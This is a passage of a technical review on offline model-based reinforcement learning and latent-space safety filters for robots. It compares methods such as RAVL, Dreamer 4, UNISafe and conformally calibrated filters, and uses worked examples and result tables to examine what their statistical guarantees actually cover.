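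LOMPO's penalty would not protect the robot in this situation even if the ensemble's members disagreed. The penalty changes the rewards during training, when every rollout starts from a recorded image. During deployment, the policy turns each camera image into an action without using the ensemble. To react to an unfamiliar scene, an agent needs a separate check during deployment.

Tian and colleagues' 2026 results on Wall give some indirect evidence on how useful disagreement is in a current latent model. Their penalty based on disagreement among five predictors improved CEM's success rate, but by less than their round-trip check did. Disagreement was therefore useful but missed failures that the round-trip check caught. The faulty position labels may explain the gap, since predictors trained on the same wrong labels would tend to agree on them. However, these results only compare success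 rates. A direct test of calibration would measure disagreement and real prediction error on the same transitions, including some outside the recordings, and check whether they rise together.

LOMPO's high scores are not such a test either, because pessimism can help for other reasons. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained agents on recordings of a hopping robot after replacing the rewards with zeros, random numbers or the negated true rewards. Many of the resulting policies still outperformed the policy that collected the data. They attribute this to a "survival instinct". A pessimistic agent avoids actions that lead outside the data, and in these recordings the policies that stay inside the data for a long time are also the ones that don't fall over. Their proof covers MOPO and MOReL, but their experiments used other algorithms.

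A crude measure of distance from the data could therefore produce a good score without tracking the model's error. Li and colleagues warn that the bias towards staying close to the recordings can also be harmful, even with the right rewards, if the recordings mostly show behaviour that the user does not want.

### Failure with a perfect model

Model error is not the only problem in offline model-based reinforcement learning. In *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024) replaced the learned model with the true simulator and left the rest of the training unchanged. This made all penalties based on model uncertainty zero, but scores fell by more than 80% on five of nine datasets.

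The cause is the combination of short rollouts with a learned value function. To keep errors from growing, these methods imagine only a few steps from each recorded state, typically between one and five. They estimate what happens afterwards with a function Q(s, a), the expected return after taking action a in state s, and train it with the update

Q(s, a) ← r + γ·Q(s′, π(s′)).

Suppose an agent moves at most 1 unit per step along a line, the recordings cover positions 0 to 10, and every rollout has five steps. The agent can reach position 14.5 only on its fifth step. In the training data, 14.5 therefore appears only as a next state s′ and never as a state s, so the update uses its value but never corrects it. Sims and colleagues call such states edge-of-reach.

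If Q happens to be too high at 14.5, the policy learns to go there. Its rollouts always end on arrival, so training never reveals that the state is worthless. The inflated value spreads back to earlier states, and because one network estimates all the values, increasing the earlier ones can raise the value at the edge again. In one experiment, Q grew beyond 10¹⁰. The model's errors could not explain this growth, because values that large would require rewards of about 10⁸ per step, and the predicted rewards stayed below 10 and were no higher than the real ones.

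Sims and colleagues confirmed the explanation in a small two-dimensional world with exact dynamics. Training failed when rollouts lasted 10 steps and episodes lasted 30. When they corrected the values only at edge-of-reach states, which were 0.4% of the states that came up in training, the agent learned the task.

The practical remedy, Reach-Aware Value Learning (RAVL), trains an ensemble of value functions, usually ten, and uses the lowest estimate in each update. Where training has corrected the values, the estimates are close together, say 9.8, 10 and 10.1, and taking the lowest changes little. At an edge-of-reach state they might be 3, 40 and 500, and taking the lowest stops the high estimates from steering the policy towards that state. The table compares RAVL with MOBILE, a strong method that penalises model uncertainty. Each score averages six training runs.

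| Robot and data | MOBILE, learned model | MOBILE, true dynamics | RAVL, learned model | RAVL, true dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah, mixed | 71.7 | 72.2 | 74.9 | 77.3 |
| Hopper, medium | 106.6 | 17.2 | 90.6 | 101.6 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 112.6 | 6.1 | 110.1 | 107.2 |
| Walker, medium | 87.7 | 7.2 | 86.3 | 101.2 |
| Walker, medium-expert | 115.2 | 7.7 | 115.5 | 103.5 |

Performance on the cheetah did not collapse, so the claim by Sims and colleagues that existing methods "completely fail" is too broad, but the hopper and walker results clearly support it. Sims and colleagues conclude that the older penalties worked largely by accident. Model uncertainty tends to be higher far from the data, where edge-of-reach states also lie. MOPO's penalty correlated with the spread among RAVL's value functions at 0.27 to 0.49, which supports a partial overlap between uncertain states and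 edge-of-reach states.

The argument may apply less to MOReL's original design. According to *A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025), MOReL's halting rule was meant to make severely shortened rollouts unnecessary, and longer rollouts leave fewer states at the edge.

The case for RAVL is weaker with images. On a benchmark of walking and running robots, it averaged 37.6, compared with 35.5 for a latent model with only a disagreement penalty and 26.9 for LOMPO. Scores typically vary by 7 to 12 points between training runs, so the gap between the first two is too small to show which is better. RAVL also did better on these tasks when it kept the disagreement penalty, so model error seems to matter with images too. Sims and colleagues say that edge-of-reach effects dominate on the standard benchmarks because the learned models are very accurate.

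LeWorldModel's planner cannot have this problem, because it scores only the predicted final state and uses no learned value for what comes later.

### Dreamer 4 and the pull towards recorded behaviour

An agent can also stay near the data without estimating the model's error, by limiting how far its actions depart from the recorded ones. *Efficient Offline Policy Optimization with a Learned Model* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2022) does this with ROSMO, which looks one step ahead in a latent model and also trains its policy to copy recorded actions that the model estimates to be better than average. On Atari games, ROSMO reached a normalised score of 194%. MuZero Unplugged, which searches many steps ahead in the same kind of model and can reach states far outside the data, scored 151%.

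In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025), Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap applied a similar restraint on a much larger scale. Their agent, Dreamer 4, learned to obtain diamonds in Minecraft from recordings alone, which they say no agent had done before. The task takes over 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions. An earlier Dreamer, introduced in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), also found diamonds, but it learned by playing the game for up to 100 million steps.

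Dreamer 4 trains in three phases.

1. An encoder learns to compress video by reconstructing images with missing patches. A large predictor then learns to turn noisy versions of the next latent state into clean ones, given the past and the actions. Most of the video can lack action labels.
2. The agent learns to predict the recorded actions and rewards for a given task, such as mining a particular material. The predicted images can depend on the actions but not directly on the task, so the model cannot simply assume that an agent with a certain task will succeed at it.
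3. The agent improves its policy on imagined rollouts, with the predictor frozen. Each rollout starts from a recorded situation.

In the third phase, the agent estimates for each imagined step whether the outcome was better or worse than expected. It makes the actions in the better group more likely and those in the worse group less likely, and adds

0.3 · KL(π ‖ π_prior),

where π_prior is a frozen copy of the policy that imitated the recordings. This term grows quickly when the policy prefers an action that the recorded players hardly ever took. With two possible actions, raising one from 40% under the prior to 50% costs 0.006, but raising it from 1% to 50% costs 0.48.

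The update also ignores how much better than expected an outcome was. Hafner and colleagues chose this so that tasks with large rewards would not dominate the others, but it also means that a large imagined gain caused by a model error changes the policy no more than a slight improvement does.

Neither mechanism measures whether a prediction is right, and the training objective has no ensemble or uncertainty penalty. The agent relies on the predictor being accurate for behaviour close to that of the recorded players. Each imagined rollout still ends with a value estimate, so edge-of-reach states are possible in principle, although a policy that stays close to recorded behaviour has less freedom to reach them. In a scene unlike the recordings, the imitating policy is unreliable, so staying close to it offers no protection.

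## Safety filters that distrust unfamiliar latent states

A safety filter checks each action as the robot takes it, whereas LOMPO and Dreamer 4 apply caution only during training. The filter lets a task policy act as long as the predicted future stays clear of failure, and otherwise substitutes a safer action. However, it relies on the world model to predict danger, and in an unfamiliar situation the model can wrongly predict that an action is safe. Newer filters therefore treat unfamiliar predictions as dangerous, or become more cautious when predictions turn out to be wrong. Both approaches prevented many failures in tests, but their statistical guarantees are much narrower than a guarantee that the robot will be safe.

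### A car that must brake before a wall

Suppose a car drives towards a wall at 10 metres per second and can brake at most at 5 metres per second squared. It needs 10²/(2·5) = 10 metres to stop. At 8 metres from the wall it has not crashed yet, but no action can prevent the crash.

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a method from control theory, finds such states. An engineer defines a margin ℓ(s) that is negative when state s counts as a failure. For the car, ℓ is the distance to the wall. The safety value V(s) is the smallest margin that the car will ever have if it takes the best possible actions from s onwards:

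V(s) = min{ℓ(s), max over a of V(f(s, a))},

where f(s, a) is the next state. At distance d and speed v, the car's value is d − v²/10, which is 2 at 12 metres and −2 at 8 metres. The states with a negative value make up what *Designing Latent Safety Filters using Pre-Trained Vision Models* (2025) calls the backward reachable set, from which failure is inevitable.

The filter predicts the state that the proposed action leads to and accepts the action if that state's value is above a small threshold, say 0.5. At 12 metres from the wall, the policy proposes to hold the car's speed for a tenth of a second. This leads to a distance of 11 metres and a value of 1, so the filter accepts. At 11 metres, the same proposal leads to a value of 0, so the filter brakes instead, and the car stops 1 metre from the wall.

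### Learning the safety value in imagination

It is hard to write down a margin for spilled sweets, or equations for how they slide out of a bag, so Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) moved the calculation into latent space in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*. Their filter, LatentSafe, gets the margin from a classifier trained on images labelled "safe" or "failed", and uses the world model in place of f. A reinforcement-learning algorithm then learns V from imagined rollouts that start from recorded images.

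In one simulated task, a robot arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones without knocking them over. In one failed attempt, the safety value was already negative at step 14, when the red blocks began to tip, but the classifier detected the failure only at step 28, when they had fallen. Over 50 attempts, the filter lowered the failure rate from 36% to 20%. On a real arm lifting an open bag of Skittles, it reduced attempts with a spill by 63.6%, which is consistent with a drop from 11 to 4 given 15 attempts per condition.

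Gaps in the data can make such a filter too cautious. When Nakamura and colleagues trained a world model on recordings in which a car never turned right, the filter rejected states where only a right turn could avoid the obstacle. This wastes time but doesn't make the car less safe. Gaps can also make a filter not cautious enough.

### An imagined escape

*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) shows this with a simulated car that has to avoid two regions, one of which it never entered in the recordings. When the dynamics model rolled out actions that drove the car into that region, the imagined car jumped to a safe position elsewhere. A safety value learned from such rollouts is high for actions that really lead to failure, so the filter accepts them.

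Checking whether the predicted state looks familiar does not help much, because the imagined car ends up in a familiar state, as did the adversarial plans that novelty scores missed. In a test where the recordings contained no failures, a filter that checked only the familiarity of latent states detected 56% of the unsafe states, while one that checked each latent state together with the action detected 87%.

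*Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) describes a related problem in the recurrent world models of the earlier Dreamer agents. Rollouts that started in unfamiliar states drifted back towards well-covered parts of latent space. Ensemble disagreement fell as they drifted, even though the predictions remained wrong. Disagreement was still informative about single transitions, but it did not reveal the error accumulated over the rollout. Berger and colleagues caution that their evidence for the drift itself is qualitative.

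### How UNISafe works

UNISafe, the filter that Seo and colleagues propose, measures uncertainty at every transition and counts an uncertain transition as a failure.

1. Train the world model and the failure classifier on labelled recordings, then freeze the world model.
2. Train five or ten small networks to predict the next latent state from the current one and the action. Each outputs a Gaussian distribution.
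3. For each imagined transition, compute the uncertainty u, which is the entropy of the networks' combined distribution minus the average entropy of their separate distributions.
4. Choose a threshold ε using recordings held out from training.
5. Replace the margin ℓ(z) with min{ℓ(z), κ·(ε − u)}, where κ is a positive constant. The new margin is negative if the classifier detects a failure or if u exceeds ε.
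6. Learn the safety value from imagined rollouts with this margin.

The subtraction in step 3 removes ordinary noise, so u is zero when all networks predict the same distribution, however broad it is. If five equally broad predictions do not overlap, u reaches ln 5, or about 1.6.

V is the smallest margin along the whole rollout, so a later return to familiar states cannot raise it. If the imagined car jumps to a safe state, V is still negative as long as the networks disagreed about the jump. The filter also avoids states from which the robot could not avoid entering unfamiliar ones.

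During use, UNISafe overrides the policy if u exceeds ε or the value is too low. An additional rule halts the robot if even the safe action is too uncertain. In demonstrations with a Jenga tower, the filter kept working when the target block had a new colour and halted the robot when the scene looked very different from the recordings.

### Calibrating the threshold

UNISafe sets its threshold ε by conformal calibration, which Hirano and Tsukamoto also used to bound the tracking error of their Koopman controller. Suppose an engineer has nine held-out recordings and scores each by the 90th percentile of the uncertainty across its transitions. The sorted scores are 0.20, 0.30, 0.35, 0.40, 0.50, 0.55, 0.60, 0.70 and 0.90. For a guarantee of 80%, the engineer takes the score with rank 0.8·(9 + 1) = 8, so ε = 0.70. If a tenth recording is exchangeable with these nine, its score is equally likely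 to have any rank from 1 to 10, so it has an 80% chance of being at most 0.70. For the Jenga task, Seo and colleagues used 30 recordings and a level of 90%, so the threshold was the 28th smallest score.

The guarantee limits false alarms in familiar conditions. It does not establish how many unfamiliar transitions the filter will catch, because the calibration recordings contain none. It also does not support Seo and colleagues' conclusion that any transition above the threshold is reliably unfamiliar. If 10 of 1,000 transitions are unfamiliar and the filter wrongly flags 5% of the others, it raises about 50 false alarms and at most 10 correct ones.

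A shift in conditions weakens the guarantee further. Suppose dim light adds 0.3 to every score. Five of the nine recordings would then exceed 0.70, so a filter meant to raise an alarm in one familiar recording out of five would do so in more than half. If the shift instead makes the networks agree on wrong predictions, the scores stay low and the filter raises no alarm. The filter's interventions also cause a shift, because they lead to trajectories that nobody recorded.

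UNISafe's accuracy depends heavily on its threshold. On the simulated car, raising the calibrated threshold by 0.3 reduced the share of unsafe states UNISafe detected from 95% to 43%. Lowering the threshold by 0.3 reduced the share of safe states UNISafe accepted from 93% to 85%.

### Fewer failures, more interruptions

In the main simulated test, an arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three and leave the top block resting on the bottom one. Seo and colleagues trained on 3,000 recordings and tested from 1,000 starting positions. The last row shows a variant of UNISafe that does not separate noise from lack of knowledge.

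| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished | Actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| LatentSafe | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| UNISafe, total uncertainty | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

UNISafe halved the failure rate of the unfiltered policy but replaced five times as many actions as LatentSafe did. The figures do not show how many of these interventions were necessary, although the increase in unfinished attempts suggests that some were not. The variant in the last row failed slightly less often than UNISafe, although Seo and colleagues state that UNISafe had the lowest failure rate. This variant left more than a quarter of the attempts unfinished.

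In a harder version of the task with varied block sizes, weights and friction, the policy failed in 52% of attempts without a filter, 49% with LatentSafe and 22% with UNISafe. Seo and colleagues also trained a policy with LOMPO's uncertainty penalty on the original task. That policy failed in 63% of attempts, so the penalty alone did not make it safe. Adding UNISafe cut failures to 26% but left 33% of attempts unfinished, so success rose only from 36% to 41%.

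UNISafe helps most when there is little data near unsafe states. With 1,000 careful recordings and 50 random ones, it kept the simulated car safe for 82% of difficult starting positions, compared with 63% for LatentSafe. With 500 random recordings, the two filters distinguished safe from unsafe states equally well.

In the hardware test, Seo and colleagues replayed 50 action sequences that had toppled a real Jenga tower. The tower fell in 8% of replays with UNISafe and 82% with LatentSafe. Because every sequence had previously failed, the test does not show how often UNISafe would interrupt a good move.

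### Hazards that the encoder drops

If examples of hazards are available, an engineer can calibrate a filter to limit missed hazards instead of false alarms. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, did this in a simulated maze where a ball had to avoid the walls and a block. They gave each filter at most a 2% chance of accepting a new hazard, assuming that the new hazard is exchangeable with the calibration hazards. The filters used different latent states.

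| Latent state from | Hazards accepted | Block hazards accepted | Safe actions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| The world model | 1.8% | 15.3% | 30.2% |
| A world model also trained on safety labels | 2.1% | 11.6% | 31.8% |
| A separate safety encoder | 2.1% | 2.9% | 16.1% |

The first filter met the target on average but missed 15.3% of the hazards that the block caused. The block was visible in the images, but the world model's encoder left it out of the latent state. Mootz and colleagues built 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same action was safe in one scene and hazardous in the other. The first filter made the same decision in both scenes of every pair. No threshold or ensemble can fix this, because both scenes have practically the same latent state.

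Unnecessary refusals also kept the planner from reaching some of its goals. It reached 72% of the reachable goals without a filter, 39% with the first filter and 72% with the separate safety encoder. That encoder also reduced the share of episodes ending in wall contact from 37% to 6%. These results come from a single maze, and the calibration used random actions, so the 2% limit does not apply to the actions a planner chooses.

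### Adjusting the filter to observed errors

A fixed threshold cannot respond to changes after calibration. Adaptive conformal inference updates the limit while the robot acts. The user chooses α, the share of steps on which an error may exceed the limit. After each step, the method computes

α(t+1) = α(t) + λ·(α − err(t)),

where err(t) is 1 if the latest error exceeded the limit and 0 otherwise. The next limit is the value that a fraction 1 − α(t+1) of past errors did not exceed. With α = 0.2 and λ = 0.05, each error above the limit lowers α(t) by 0.04, which raises the limit, and every other step raises α(t) by 0.01. The two balance when one error in five is above the limit.

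In *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026) present ACoFi, which adjusts a filter's switching threshold by comparing the safety value estimated for an action with an updated estimate once the next image arrives. They call the guarantee "soft" because it limits only the long-run share of wrong estimates. The filter becomes more cautious in response to early violations.

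Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, object that a safety value can be self-consistent even when the model it was learned from is wrong. They measure the model's error directly, as the distance between the predicted latent state and the encoding of the next real image. An upper limit on this error sets the radius of a ball around the next prediction, and the filter uses the lowest safety value it can find in the ball. For example, if a prediction has a value of 0.6 and the lowest value in a small ball around it is 0.5, the filter accepts the action. After several large errors, the ball may grow to include a latent state in which a vase is tipping over, with a value of −0.2, and the filter intervenes.

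Very large balls would contain latent states that match no real scene, so Cao and Bansal cap the radius using trajectory-level calibration, as UNISafe does. The filter starts at this cap and adapts the radius as it collects errors.

### What the coverage guarantee covers

Cao and Bansal prove that, with a probability of at least 1 − α_cal, the share of T steps on which the error exceeds the radius is at most

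α + α_traj + (max(α, 1 − α) + λ)/(T·λ).

α_traj and α_cal are the tolerances used to calibrate the cap. With α = 0.2 and λ = 0.05, the last term is 17/T. In the simulated arm task, α_traj was 0.1 and α_cal was 0.05, so the bound over 100 steps is 47% and holds with 95% probability. On the real arm, both tolerances were 0.25, so the bound for a ten-second run at 15 steps per second is 56% and holds with only 75% probability.

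The guarantee therefore allows the error to exceed the radius on about half the steps of a short task, and these steps could all come just before a collision. It also covers only prediction errors. An accident could still happen when the true latent state lies inside the ball, because the learned safety value may be wrong or the safe policy may fail.

Without the cap, the long-run limit would hold for any sequence of errors, because enough large errors would make the radius infinite. With the cap, the proof requires the new run to be exchangeable with the calibration runs. Cao and Bansal acknowledge that the filter's recovery actions can violate this assumption and that their method has no formal safety guarantee.

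### Errors that an ensemble misses

In one simulation, a car entered a slippery zone that made it 1.5 times as fast as in the recordings. The ensemble's disagreement stayed below UNISafe's threshold until the car crashed. LatentSafe and ACoFi did not prevent the crash either. But the prediction error rose sharply as the car entered the zone, and Cao and Bansal's filter steered it away from the obstacle.

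They also tested the filters on a simulated arm that had to carry a globe past a vase, after changing the model's time step or delaying its images. Their filter had the highest success rate and far fewer failures than LatentSafe and ACoFi. UNISafe failed least often, but it flagged so many states as unfamiliar that the robot frequently stalled.

In the hardware test, a robot arm threw a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. Each of four filters was tested on 20 failing and 20 successful throws under each of three conditions, for a total of 480 runs. When the arm jerked the tomato out, UNISafe and Cao and Bansal's filter rescued many throws that would have failed, while LatentSafe and ACoFi rescued few. When the images arrived ten steps late, about two-thirds of a second, the best competing filter rescued half as many throws as Cao and Bansal's. The search inside the ball raised the computing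 time per step from about 18 to 40 milliseconds, still fast enough for the robot.

Prediction error can also fail to reveal an encoder's mistake. If the encoder makes the same mistake in every image, as in the earlier example of the recoloured block, the error can stay low, which keeps the ball small.

### When the evidence comes too late

A filter that relies on observed errors can respond only after the robot has acted and the next image has arrived. Suppose the car from the first example reaches ice that halves its braking power, so that it needs 20 metres to stop from 10 metres per second. The filter still predicts a stopping distance of 10 metres and starts to brake with 11 metres left. A tenth of a second later, it can detect the error because the car is moving slightly faster than predicted. By then the car needs 19 metres to stop and has only 10 left.

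If the car had braked lightly on the same ice 30 metres from the wall, the filter would have detected the problem in time. The slippery zone in the simulation was similarly favourable, because the car's speed changed before it reached the obstacle. When the first sign of an error is a falling vase, no later adjustment can undo the damage. ACoFi has the same delay, so its limit on the long-run share of errors offers little protection if a single failure is irreversible.

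UNISafe can reject an action before the robot tries it, but only if the ensemble disagrees about the outcome. A filter that used both signals would miss fewer dangers but would probably interrupt the robot more often. It would still have trouble with a sudden shift if the ensemble agreed about the outcome. After a long run of accurate predictions, the ball has shrunk, so the filter is least cautious when the shift arrives.
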